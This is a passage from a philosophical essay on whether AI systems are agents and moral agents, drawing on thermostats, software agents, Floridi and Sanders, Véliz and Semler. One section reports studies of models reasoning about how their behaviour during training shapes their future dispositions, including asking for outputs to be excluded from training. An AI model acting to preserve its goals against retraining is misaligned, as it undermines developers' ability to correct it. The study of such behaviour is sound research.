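This is useful for engineers who want to know what training has shaped a program to do, but less useful for deciding whether the program itself acts. If doors worked differently, manufacturers would make differently shaped doorstops, but that does not make a doorstop an agent, because the manufacturers would be the ones adapting. Similarly, to decide whether a car did something on the night of a crash, we should include only the processes that were still operating in it that night.

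Software agents are harder to classify. The language model's parameters usually stay fixed while the agent works, and in that respect the agent resembles the ordinary thermostat. But its behaviour can still change, because earlier results become part of its input. For example, if someone changed the computer so that the command for saving a file deleted it, the agent might notice that the file was missing, restore it and use a different command from then on.

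Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on what "policy" means. If it means the complete function from everything the model has read to its next action, the policy stays the same. But by that definition the learning thermostat also fails the test, because it follows a fixed rule for learning from its records. A better test is whether a system changes what it does once it has evidence that its actions now have different effects. A software agent can pass this test, though it may adapt to some changes and miss others.

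*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more technical problem with Kenton and colleagues' procedure. They distinguish ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, which determine how one ordinary variable depends on others. A modeller can draw essentially the same causal model with or without separate mechanism variables, but the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also notes that the procedure is theoretical and that researchers can't readily apply it, and proposes instead a continuous measure based on how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a certain goal.

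### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables a modeller includes. If the model leaves out what an agent wants, for example, the procedure may mistake one of the causes of that outcome for the goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency has this kind of dependence. We can set out their argument as follows:

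1. A system is an agent only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal.
2. Whether a system meets each condition depends on an earlier choice that is arbitrary.
3. Therefore, whether a system is an agent depends on these choices, which together form a "reference frame".

The conditions come largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, though Abel and colleagues separate having a goal from adapting to pursue it. Abel and colleagues defend premise 2 one condition at a time. They illustrate the boundary condition with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we could treat as part of the person or of the surroundings. An engineer could likewise draw a program's boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers. They use Kenton and colleagues' point about variables to show that the source of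 an action depends on a choice.

Abel and colleagues argue that we can find a goal to fit any behaviour. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C wants to do that, and that a rock wants to roll downhill. To dismiss such goals as meaningless we need a further principle, and they think our choice of principle is arbitrary. Adaptation raises a similar problem. A program that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if adaptation means any change in output, but not if it requires a change in the program's rule.

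The best reply is that a result can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but anyone who says that a parked car is moving at 100 km/h relative to the road is wrong. Similarly, once we decide to leave a thermostat's designers out of the test and to reverse the heater, the thermostat either adapts or it doesn't. The thermostat alone can fail while the thermostat and its designers together pass, because these are different systems.

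Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply for boundaries and answer that their argument does not depend on boundaries alone. But the other choices have constraints too. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use only variables they know how to measure and change, and to ensure that no variable's value logically rules out a value of another. Experiments then eliminate many of the silly goals. The rock, for example, still rolls downhill if we change where that leads. Barandiaran and colleagues would dismiss the broken thermostat's goal because they accept only norms that come from the system's own organisation. Someone might reject that condition, but that would be a disagreement about what agency is rather than a choice of frame.

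The reply still leaves some choices open. Kenton and colleagues concede that a model's level of detail may affect whether it reveals an agent, so two careful modellers could disagree about a borderline case. Abel and colleagues offer no formal proof and leave open how to choose a frame. It is best to state the frame along with the result. "This software agent, with its memory but without its training, adapts when its commands stop working" is more informative than "this software agent is an agent", and other people can check it.

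### Effort and ability

Researchers have also tested how language models pursue goals that people give them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. A model may build a poor tower because it can't measure the blocks accurately or because it doesn't bother to. They define goal-directedness as follows:

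goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose random choices would produce a tower of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would produce one of 17 cm, and the model builds one of 16 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then 0.5. A model with limited abilities can still score the maximum of 1 if it uses them fully.

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower by choosing two blocks out of three, four or five. Each measurement was slightly unreliable, so it made sense to measure the same block several times. In a simpler task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. They used the errors from this task to simulate how well the model would choose blocks if it measured just as carefully when building the tower.

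The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap between its abilities and its use of them, but did not close it. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something fairly stable about each model.

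These models are now well out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current software agents. The measure is also unsuitable as a threshold for agency, because an employee who measures a shelf once when they should have measured it three times is still an agent. Everitt and colleagues add that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. If so, the apparent lack of effort could be the pursuit of a different goal.

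### Looking inside a model

If we judge a system only by its behaviour, we can also mistake a false belief for the lack of a goal. Someone who walks the wrong way to the station may be trying to get there with a bad map. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for internal maps in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, while it moved through grids towards a goal. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from no walls to a complete maze. The researchers generated ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each grid.

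The model made more mistakes on larger and more complicated grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Removing the door is similar to making the food unappealing in Dung's test for habits, and by that standard the model mostly acted for the goal but showed traces of habit.

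Arghal and colleagues looked for the model's map of the grid by training a separate classifier to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The classifier was right about 70% of the time. The resulting map was imprecise, but it usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the map. This suggests that the model often failed because its map was wrong, not because its moves were no longer aimed at the goal.

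This is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the model combines a representation of the world with a goal, as the high threshold requires. Some of the matches would happen by chance, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal. A classifier may also find information in a model that has no effect on what the model does. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity directly, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They conclude that they have not yet shown that the map causes the moves.

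### Goals that nobody assigned

The goals in these experiments came from the prompt, but *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes behaviour that may depend on something else. Agents running on the language model GLM-5.2 analysed medical data in which an exposure had a harmful effect. The data were the same whether the prompt called the exposure a vaccine, alcohol or "exposure X", but the agents could choose how to analyse them. For example, they could adjust for medication that people took after the exposure, which can hide part of the exposure's effect.

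When the exposure was a vaccine, only 12% of the agents' conclusions were affirmative. The figure rose to 28% when the prompt specified that the agents should estimate the total effect, and to 46% when it also explained which variables came after the exposure. These changes brought the vaccine results closer to those for alcohol and exposure X. The agents' own choices therefore had more influence when the instructions were less specific.

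The agents may have been trying to avoid a conclusion that would make a vaccine look dangerous, or the word "vaccine" may have triggered a familiar style of analysis, much as the useless key attracted GPT-OSS-20B. Kenton and colleagues' approach suggests a way to distinguish these explanations. Researchers could give the agents data for which every reasonable analysis gives the same answer, and tell them so. The agents' preference for their original analysis should then disappear if they chose it to avoid the conclusion, but remain if it was only a habit.

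### Reasoning about future training

A language model might also try to influence what it will be like after further training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports signs of this in transcripts from standard evaluations. GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that developers might use its output for training. In some cases it reasoned that if it did something misaligned now, training could make that behaviour more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. The tasks didn't mention training or future models, and Højmark and Newman, at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, had not tried to elicit such reasoning.

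They call this "update-aware reasoning", and they worry that a model with bad goals could use it to preserve those goals by behaving well during training. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting goals its developers wanted it to have. OpenAI has described similar reasoning in one of its internal models during reinforcement learning. That model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes considered the risk but went ahead. In other cases it asked for its output to be left out of training, or for a negative reward.

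These findings are relevant to Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that a language model has no norms of its own because nothing it does helps sustain the model. If a model behaves well partly so that training will preserve its good behaviour, its actions help maintain the dispositions that produced them. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person's habits as working the same way.

The evidence is much too weak to show that this happens. The transcripts show that GLM-5.3 can produce such reasoning, but it might have acted the same way without it. The loop is also incomplete unless developers train on the output, and they do not have to train on evaluation transcripts. Even when they do, they decide what to reward, supply the computers and keep them running. GLM-5.3 therefore does not meet Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition.

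It is also unclear what the model is trying to achieve. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed from the model's attempts to work out what would earn a reward during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has found that reasoning about tests and rewards can become so elaborate that researchers struggle to tell whether a model thinks it is in training. GLM-5.3's apparent concern for its future behaviour might therefore be another attempt to please its grader. The norm could still become the model's own, as a child's learned norms can, but we don't know whether GLM-5.3 would follow it when it had no approval to gain.

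Researchers could test whether a model is trying to shape its future behaviour by telling it in some runs that nobody will train on its output, and in others that training will discourage whatever it does. If it is, its choices should differ between the two. A difference would be good evidence, by Kenton and colleagues' standard, of a goal that extends beyond the current task, but it would not show that the model maintains itself.

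Passing would not show that GLM-5.3 is a moral agent either, even though a model that considers what kind of agent to be can sound as if it is examining its conscience. The learning thermostat passes Kenton and colleagues' test, but nobody would blame it for letting the room get too cold while it learned what had happened to the heater. Orseau and colleagues' triangle counts as an agent because it heads for a balloon. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition and says it captures functional agency, as opposed to phenomenal agency, so passing is not evidence of felt experience either. A system could pass all of these tests, whether its goal was cruel or kind, without being able to recognise a moral reason for or against that goal.

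## What moral agency requires beyond agency

Philosophers have expected moral agents to do more than recognise moral reasons. Having moral duties, being open to blame and being morally competent are also distinct, and an agent can have some of these without the others. Semler gives the example of Lennie, in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, who has a serious cognitive impairment. Lennie kills several animals and then a woman without intending to, and knows to some extent that he has done wrong. We can say that he acted wrongly without holding him responsible.

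Semler therefore distinguishes deontic (duty-related) moral agents, whose actions can be morally right or wrong, from responsible moral agents, who can also deserve blame. Only responsible moral agents are moral agents in the full sense. Lennie and many children may be only deontic moral agents.

Semler also argues from coercion, using the case of someone who steals a colleague's dog under threat. Semler thinks the theft is still wrong, although the thief may not be responsible for it, and infers that some agents might be capable only of wrongs for which they are not responsible. But the theft may be wrong only because the thief can normally answer for their actions, and a bad enough threat might make it permissible. Lennie is a better example because he was never able to answer for his actions.

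### Floridi and Sanders: moral agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that a moral agent does not need free will, mental states or responsibility, so they use the term in a weaker sense than is usual in philosophy. This weaker usage is fairly common. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that several authors borrow "agent" from software engineering when they write about artificial moral agents, and that questions of responsibility and rights do not arise with this usage.

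For Floridi and Sanders, something is an agent only at a particular level of abstraction, which is the set of features that an observer takes into account. At a given level, an agent has three properties:

- interactivity, which means that it and its environment can act on each other;
- autonomy, which means that it can change its state without a stimulus from outside;
- adaptability, which means that it can change the rules by which it changes its state.

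"On the Morality of Artificial Agents" uses Menace, a set of about 300 matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses, to show why the level of abstraction matters. Each box stands for a position and contains coloured beads that stand for moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose each move, removes the beads that led to a loss, and adds more of those that led to a draw or a win. If we watch a single game, we can't see Menace's rule change, so it is not adaptable and not an agent. If we watch a long series of games, we see it stop losing, so it is an agent. If we can also look inside the boxes, we see that it follows one fixed procedure throughout, so it is not an agent.

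Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent that can perform "morally qualifiable" actions, meaning actions that can cause moral good or evil. Suppose two carers in a hospital, one a human being and the other a machine, monitor their patients, make their own decisions and revise their methods as they learn. One kills a patient and the other cures one, but we cannot tell from this description which carer is the human. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

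They agree that it would be ridiculous to blame the machine, so they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is morally accountable for any good or evil it is the source of, but morally responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. A search-and-rescue dog is accountable for saving a life even though it thinks it is playing a game. Oedipus was accountable for killing his father but not responsible, because he had tried to avoid it.

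Floridi and Sanders also use the word "threshold", but for the line between good and evil agents, not the line between agents and other things. An agent is morally good if all its actions keep some quantity within an agreed limit, and evil if any action exceeds the limit:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ t

Here the x's are the features the observer considers, f combines them into one number, and t is a limit people set by ethical judgement. For an email filter, f could be the percentage of messages it puts in the wrong folder. If t is 1%, a filter that misplaces 8 messages in 1,000 is a good moral agent and one that misplaces 12 is an evil moral agent.

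One difficulty is that whoever writes a program can usually see how it works. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues that if a fixed table controls a program, and we look at the program as its designer does, it is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders could reply that the user's view is just as legitimate. But then a filter that is a moral agent for its users would stop being one for them as soon as the manufacturer published the code, and it is hard to believe that moral agency depends on whether the code is published.

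Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects to separating accountability from responsibility. On her view, identifying someone as a moral agent already means that we can evaluate them as responsible. Floridi and Sanders fairly reply that parents judge their young children's actions as right or wrong before the children are responsible for them. Semler's deontic moral agents fit this example well, but even they must act intentionally and have moral concepts, which children gradually acquire and an email filter does not. The filter counts as a moral agent for Floridi and Sanders only because people care about their email. If people stopped caring, it would no longer be a moral agent, although the filter itself would not have changed. The example of Oedipus does not help much either, because he lacked responsibility only on one occasion, whereas the filter could never be responsible.

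### Moral concepts

According to Semler, a responsible moral agent must be capable of intentional action, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. Semler argues that none of these requires phenomenal consciousness. The argument about intentional action is that beliefs, desires and intentions need not involve any feeling. The claim is harder to defend for the other three requirements, because so much of morality concerns how people feel.

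Having a concept means, roughly, being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which takes more than producing the right word. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A being with moral concepts should at least be able to distinguish moral rules, such as a rule against hitting other children, from conventions, such as a rule against wearing pyjamas to school.

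Some concepts that matter to morality, such as equality, have no particular feeling attached to them. Pain is the hardest case, because a being without feelings cannot know what pain is like. Semler replies that we also have a third-personal concept of pain, which we use when somebody else is hurt. A being with only this concept could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations.

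The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argues that we cannot fully grasp what "morally wrong" means without moral emotions. He compares a being that lacks them to a blind person with a device that identifies the colour of everything she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but not those that depend on what it is like to see a colour, such as why blue is calming. Semler answers that she can learn that blue calms people, and even how it affects their brains, and finds it implausible that she has no concept of blue. Semler seems right, but the blind person could have the concept and still be missing something important about the colour, so Semler needs a separate argument about understanding.

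### Responding to moral reasons

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks has two ways home, and the quicker one would injure a bystander. He first has to notice that the injury is morally relevant. He then has to treat it as a reason against taking the quicker route. Finally, he needs "regulative control", which means that he can weigh this reason against others and act on the result, and that he would have decided differently if the reasons had been different. Someone can have one of these abilities and lack another. For example, a person who struggles to read faces may not notice that someone is in pain, even though they know that pain is a reason to stop.

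People often rely on their feelings for all three. Semler replies that there are other ways to get the same information and act on it. We can recognise a violation of someone's rights from a description that stirs no feeling in us, and we sometimes have to decide against our feelings. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor frustration.

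Regulative control resembles what Kenton and colleagues test for, since both involve acting differently when circumstances change. But their learning thermostat changes only how it pursues a temperature. A being that responds to moral reasons must be able to give up or limit its goal because of what pursuing it would do to someone else. Semler describes a nonconscious agent that believes it is right to help a stranger, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps. If beliefs and desires do not require feelings, it is hard to see why this agent's reason for helping would not be a moral one.

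### Moral understanding

Someone could follow a moral rulebook, give each reason the weight the book assigns it, and have no idea why the book is right. Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills to explain what this person lacks. If you understand why it is wrong to read a friend's diary, you can follow someone else's explanation and give one in your own words. You can conclude that reading the diary is wrong because your friend wants to keep her thoughts private, and you can reach a similar conclusion about reading her messages. If someone tells you only that these things are wrong, you can work out why in both cases.

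None of these abilities seems to require feeling anything. However, Hills's list describes what people who understand something can do, so we would expect it not to include feelings. Semler also has to show that the list is complete.

The most obvious candidate is empathy. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else feels, from affective empathy, the ability to feel it with them. She argues that moral agency requires the affective kind, because psychopaths are good at the cognitive kind and poor at the affective kind. Semler suggests that psychopaths might instead be moral agents who behave badly, or that they might fail to be moral agents because they have trouble governing themselves rationally.

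Semler also points out that our own experience often does little to explain what we understand about other people. Having felt sad does not make someone understand depression, and a depressed friend might reasonably resent the suggestion that it does. We know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, and why, but we cannot imagine what its suffering is like. These examples show that we can understand the importance of an experience without having had it, but Semler admits they do not show that a being with no experiences at all could do so. No such being exists, so that claim is partly speculative.

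### Himma on free choice and knowing right from wrong

Himma's criteria, which he presents as the standard view, are that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. Brey (2014) describes the traditional notion of a moral agent in nearly the same terms.

Himma holds that to choose freely, one must at least be the direct cause of one's own behaviour. If someone injects you with a drug that makes you uncontrollably angry, you have not freely chosen what you do next. Programming differs from this because it creates whatever ability to decide the program has, rather than overriding an existing one. Genes and parents do something similar for us, and we do not usually conclude that our choices are unfree.

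List would allow a machine to meet this condition without being conscious. He defines free will as the capacity for intentional agency, for choice between alternatives, and for control over the resulting actions. This definition doesn't require a capacity for moral thought, and List thinks some animals have free will even though they largely lack that capacity. He therefore regards free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

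Himma's second condition requires four abilities. A moral agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and it must grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to deserve it. It must recognise the facts that make a principle relevant, such as that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head. It must also apply rules correctly in clear cases, for example by recognising that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone. Semler's requirements are much the same, so the main disagreement is about whether a being needs consciousness to meet them.

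Himma concedes that his two conditions do not mention consciousness, but he argues that they presuppose it because it makes no sense to praise or punish a being that cannot feel pride or shame. This argument is stronger here than it was as an argument about agency, since moral agents must be able to answer for what they do. But blaming someone involves both judging that they did wrong without an excuse and treating them in a way that is meant to make them feel it. The treatment would be pointless for a being without feelings, but the judgement might still be correct, as it can be when we blame dead tyrants, who can no longer feel shame.

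Himma could answer that the tyrants were once capable of shame, and that only beings with this capacity are proper targets of blame. Some theories of responsibility support him. P. F. Strawson, for example, explained responsibility in terms of emotions such as resentment. Semler accepts that people who hold such theories will not be persuaded that a being without feelings can be responsible. Himma's argument is much weaker if responsibility depends instead on the ability to recognise and act on moral reasons.

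### Véliz's moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves in the same way but has no experiences. Véliz asks us to imagine one that gives to charity, betrays its friends and apologises, but never feels compassion or guilt. She accepts that we can imagine such a creature doing good and harm, as hurricanes do harm, but asks whether it could be a moral agent. Algorithms matter to her argument because they behave in some ways like these "moral zombies".

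Her main argument has five steps:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer for what it does.
2. To do this, it must understand what it is to hurt or benefit someone.
3. Only a being that has felt pleasure or pain can understand this.
4. A moral zombie has never felt either.
5. Therefore, a moral zombie is not a moral agent, however well it behaves.

The third step requires sentience, not just any kind of consciousness. A being that could see colours but had never felt good or bad would fail this requirement, as would the zombie. Véliz does not require us to have had the same experience as the person we might harm. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they have some idea of what pain is.

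Véliz describes sentience as the basis of an "internal moral lab". When we consider doing something that might injure another person, we imagine the result, remember what pain is like and flinch. The memory gives us both information and a motive to stop. Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone cannot move us to act morally. She argues that an AI that felt nothing might have a list of values with a number attached to each, but would not value anything. Semler answers that a desire can move us without a feeling, and that a nonconscious agent could want other people to be well off. People also do the right thing when they expect to feel no better for it.

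Véliz adds that an algorithm cannot be persuaded with good reasons, and that the only way to change what it does is to program it differently. That was true of the programs she could point to in 2021, which picked out vulnerable people as customers for expensive, low-quality colleges and could not question the task. It is no longer true of software agents, which can read an objection to what they are doing and change their plans, though they might still not be responding to the objection as a reason. The zombie argument does not depend on this claim, because a moral zombie would change its mind whenever a person would.

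#### What psychopaths show

Véliz argues that greater intelligence alone would not make today's algorithms moral agents. She gives the example of psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and know what other people consider right and wrong, yet feel no remorse or sympathy. She agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that psychopaths are not full moral agents, since they do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons.

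If this is correct, intelligence is not enough for moral agency. It doesn't follow that sentience is necessary, because psychopaths are sentient. To support that further claim, Véliz argues that moral agency may require emotions such as guilt and compassion, which a being without sentience could not have. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, but this is only a correlation, and it concerns people who do feel some pain. Semler warns that few studies examine how psychopaths reason about morality, that few of these include clinical psychopaths, and that the findings often conflict. Semler also suggests that psychopaths, like Lennie, may be able to do wrong without being responsible for it.

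#### Her replies to functionalists

A functionalist about morality holds that anything that behaves like a moral agent in every respect is one. Véliz first replies that we may never build such a thing. We cannot reduce morality to a set of rules, she argues, so a programmer has to give the machine a substitute, such as "do not make people cry". The machine will then go wrong when it has to vaccinate a child. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but there will always be another case nobody thought of.

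This is a good objection to programs that follow a list of rules, but it applies less clearly to systems that learn from examples, as children partly do. Semler adds that if the problem is that we can't write morality down as rules, it lies in how we program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. The objection also doesn't apply to the zombie, which by definition would vaccinate the child.

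Véliz's second reply, which she considers more important, is that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them may escape blame and become reckless. We would also gain nothing, since locking up a robot that doesn't value its freedom is not a punishment. This is a good reason to be careful about what we call a moral agent. But a true belief can have bad effects, so the reply does not show that the functionalist is mistaken.

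### A robot on someone's foot

Véliz and Semler disagree most clearly about a case in which a moral zombie is standing on a woman's foot. She asks it to move because it is hurting her, and it moves. Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to the reason she gave.

Suppose instead that it is a robot with no feelings. Whether it responded to her reason depends partly on what it would have done in other situations. If it has a rule to step back whenever someone says "move", her pain had nothing to do with it. We could test this by varying the situation. A robot that responds to her pain should move if she winces without speaking, and it should take care not to step on anyone else. It should also stay where it is if stepping back would bring a heavy shelf down on her, and be able to explain why. A robot that did all this would have the three abilities that make up Semler's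 responsiveness to moral reasons.

Véliz could say that the robot has only learned that pain counts against an action and does not know why it should. Yet if a person born unable to feel physical pain steps off your foot because it hurts you, we would surely say they responded to your reason. Véliz can accept this, because such a person has felt other unpleasant things, such as fear and grief. But then she has to explain how having felt grief helps someone understand a crushed toe. Semler similarly asks why a little experience of one's own should be enough to understand so many experiences one has never had.

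The best answer available to Véliz is that any bad feeling teaches us what it is for something to be bad for someone. A person who has grieved can apply this to the toe, whereas the robot knows only that people avoid pain and call it bad. Semler would reply that the robot can also work out what pain does to people's lives and why they have a claim not to suffer it. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites a recent defence of the view that understanding a concept means making the right inferences, in which case a being without sentience could understand pain. If that view is right, the robot may understand everything it needs to, but it does not understand pain if doing so also requires knowing from one's own experience what is bad about it.

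Semler has the better argument that the robot responds to the woman's pain as a reason, but it is still an open question whether the robot understands why her pain matters. Semler thinks the burden of proof is on those who say that such understanding requires experience, but neither side has an example of a being that has one without the other.

### Limited moral agents

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) look for a position between these two. They deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, but they do not rule out that a future system could be a limited moral agent without being conscious.

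Formosa and colleagues start with a toaster that lights up when it is too hot to touch. The toaster turns on the light because its designer wanted to prevent burns, not because it knows that warning people is good. A toaster that turned on the light after deliberating about its obligation to warn people would still not be much of a moral agent, because it could only make toast and operate a light. A better candidate would analyse complicated situations, weigh competing principles and reach sound decisions in a wide range of new cases. Formosa and colleagues think the most promising design is a hybrid, in which a system learns from examples while ethical principles guide what it learns.

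They admit that such a system might only appear to deliberate, and say they are exploring the possibility, not arguing for it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) counts forming rules, checking them for consistency and generalising from principles as genuine moral reasoning, but leaves open whether full moral agency requires consciousness.

The meaning of "limited" is not entirely clear. The toaster's moral agency is limited because it faces so few situations. A system that could handle any situation would not be limited in this way, but we might still hesitate to blame it. Formosa and colleagues describe moral agents as beings that we can justifiably hold responsible, so they need to explain what it would mean to hold a limited moral agent responsible. One solution is to use Semler's distinction and say that a limited moral agent could be a deontic moral agent, which can act wrongly without deserving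 blame.

Formosa and colleagues are more interested in what such a system would mean for moral patients. Philosophers usually assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient. But if a being can be wronged only when it has interests and is conscious of what happens to them, a nonconscious moral agent would have duties to us and we would have none to it. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, however, Mogensen argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it. A system autonomous enough to be a moral agent might then also be a moral patient, whether or not it felt anything.

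### The test cases

An ordinary thermostat and anti-lock brakes follow fixed rules, so they are not moral agents on any of these accounts. Floridi and Sanders would count a hospital thermostat as a moral agent if it monitored the patients' well-being and could revise its own criteria for heating the ward. It would be morally good if it kept the patients close enough to an agreed standard of well-being.

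Floridi and Sanders count a dog as a moral agent if it can save lives. A dog fails Himma's conditions because it cannot deliberate on reasons. It meets Véliz's requirement of sentience, but she does not claim that sentience is enough for moral agency. Semler denies that dogs are responsible moral agents but thinks the idea that some animals can act wrongly deserves more consideration.

Floridi and Sanders also count the company as a moral agent. Semler leaves open whether a company is one, but holds that a lack of consciousness would not rule it out. Véliz's argument appears to exclude the company itself, though not the people who run it.

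A self-driving car can detect a pedestrian and brake in time without treating her possible injury as a moral reason. It may handle her as it would a fallen tree, but with a larger safety margin. If its software keeps learning, the car could still be a moral agent under Floridi and Sanders's definition, at least from the viewpoint of a passenger who cannot see the code.

The chatbot and the software agent are harder to judge by Semler's standards. A chatbot can explain why it is wrong to read a friend's diary and apply the same explanation to reading her messages, which are two of the abilities on Hills's list. Semler argued in January 2025 that AI systems had no mental states and only minimal moral competence. The systems have changed a lot since then, so we would need to test them again.

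Suppose a software agent is repairing a billing program and discovers that the program has been overcharging elderly customers. It stops and tells the user. We could test whether it did so because the customers were losing money unfairly by changing the details. If that was its reason, it should not report a problem when the customers had agreed to the higher price, and it should report the overcharging even when nobody had instructed it to report errors. Passing many such tests would be evidence that the agent responds to moral reasons. Véliz holds that it would still not be a moral agent unless it could also feel.

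## How the two questions get confused, and how to check

If Véliz is right that a being without feelings cannot be a moral agent, a software agent deserves no praise for reporting an overcharge. But it may still have acted, depending on where the threshold for agency lies, and an argument about moral agency does not settle that.

Symons and AbuMusab think that writers on AI sometimes lose track of this difference. In a paper of his own, AbuMusab complains more broadly that authors confuse agency, social agency and moral agency. A social agent, as he uses the term, can take part in social activities such as conversation. He thinks every social agent must also be an agent, but a robot arm in a factory might be an agent without being a social agent.

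AbuMusab argues that chatbots are social agents because they can hold conversations, but he openly assumes that AI systems are agents and leaves the argument for this to others. If every social agent is an agent, people who deny that chatbots are agents will also deny that they are social agents, however well they converse. A reader who took his conclusion as proof that chatbots act would be making the kind of mistake he warns about.

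### Four errors

One error is to put moral conditions into the definition of agency. Facal writes that philosophy typically understands agents as members of moral and political communities. As a definition, this would exclude wolves, and it would exclude a machine simply because it did not belong to such a community. Facal may only mean that philosophers mostly write about agents of this kind, which is true and does not confuse the two questions.

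People may also conclude that nothing acted because no moral agent was present. A carmaker might argue that its car cannot deserve blame, so the collision was a mere event, like a burst tyre. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that a dog does nothing when it bites the postman.

The opposite error is to infer blame from action. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants read about a user who told an AI system to generate money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the system more than the user. Someone who argues that the system is to blame because it chose to hack the accounts is also assuming, without saying so, that it could recognise the moral reasons against hacking and act on them. The participants may have blamed the system for other reasons, such as because it was closer to the harm, because it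 broke a moral norm and the user did not, or because they assumed that it foresaw the losses.

The last error comes from confusing two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers call a car autonomous if it drives without supervision. In moral philosophy, autonomous people govern themselves, which for Kant meant that they need no outside authority to tell them what is morally required. Véliz reviews eight senses of the word that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguished, including managing without help, thinking independently and being true to oneself. She argues that only self-government and responsiveness to reasons could show that something is a moral agent. A tornado needs no human help, and a chess computer works out its moves independently, but neither governs itself in the moral sense. Anyone who argues that a weapon should answer for its victims because it is autonomous starts with the engineering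 sense of the word and draws a conclusion that requires the moral one.

### Himma, Véliz and Brey

Himma explicitly distinguishes the two concepts, and his definition of an agent mentions only intentional states. He would make the first error only if he used his remarks about pride and shame to show that agents must be conscious.

Symons and Abumusab argue that Véliz sometimes treats consciousness as necessary for moral agency, citing page 490, and sometimes as necessary for agency, citing page 593. Her article runs from page 487 to page 497, so the second reference must be a mistake. They also acknowledge that she distinguishes agency from moral agency, since she writes that a tornado's independence does not show that it is an agent, "much less" a moral agent.

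One sentence in Véliz's article looks like the slip they describe, because it says "agent" where she seems to mean "moral agent". Replying to people who expect advanced AI to develop drives, she writes that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can "feel the pull of reason". The sentences on either side are about moral agency, so the natural reading is that an unfeeling machine cannot be a moral agent. Even taken literally, the sentence gives a condition for responding to reasons, not for being an agent. It would exclude unfeeling machines from agency only if every agent had to be able to respond to reasons. She does not say that, and her rough definition of an agent is something that can be the source of action.

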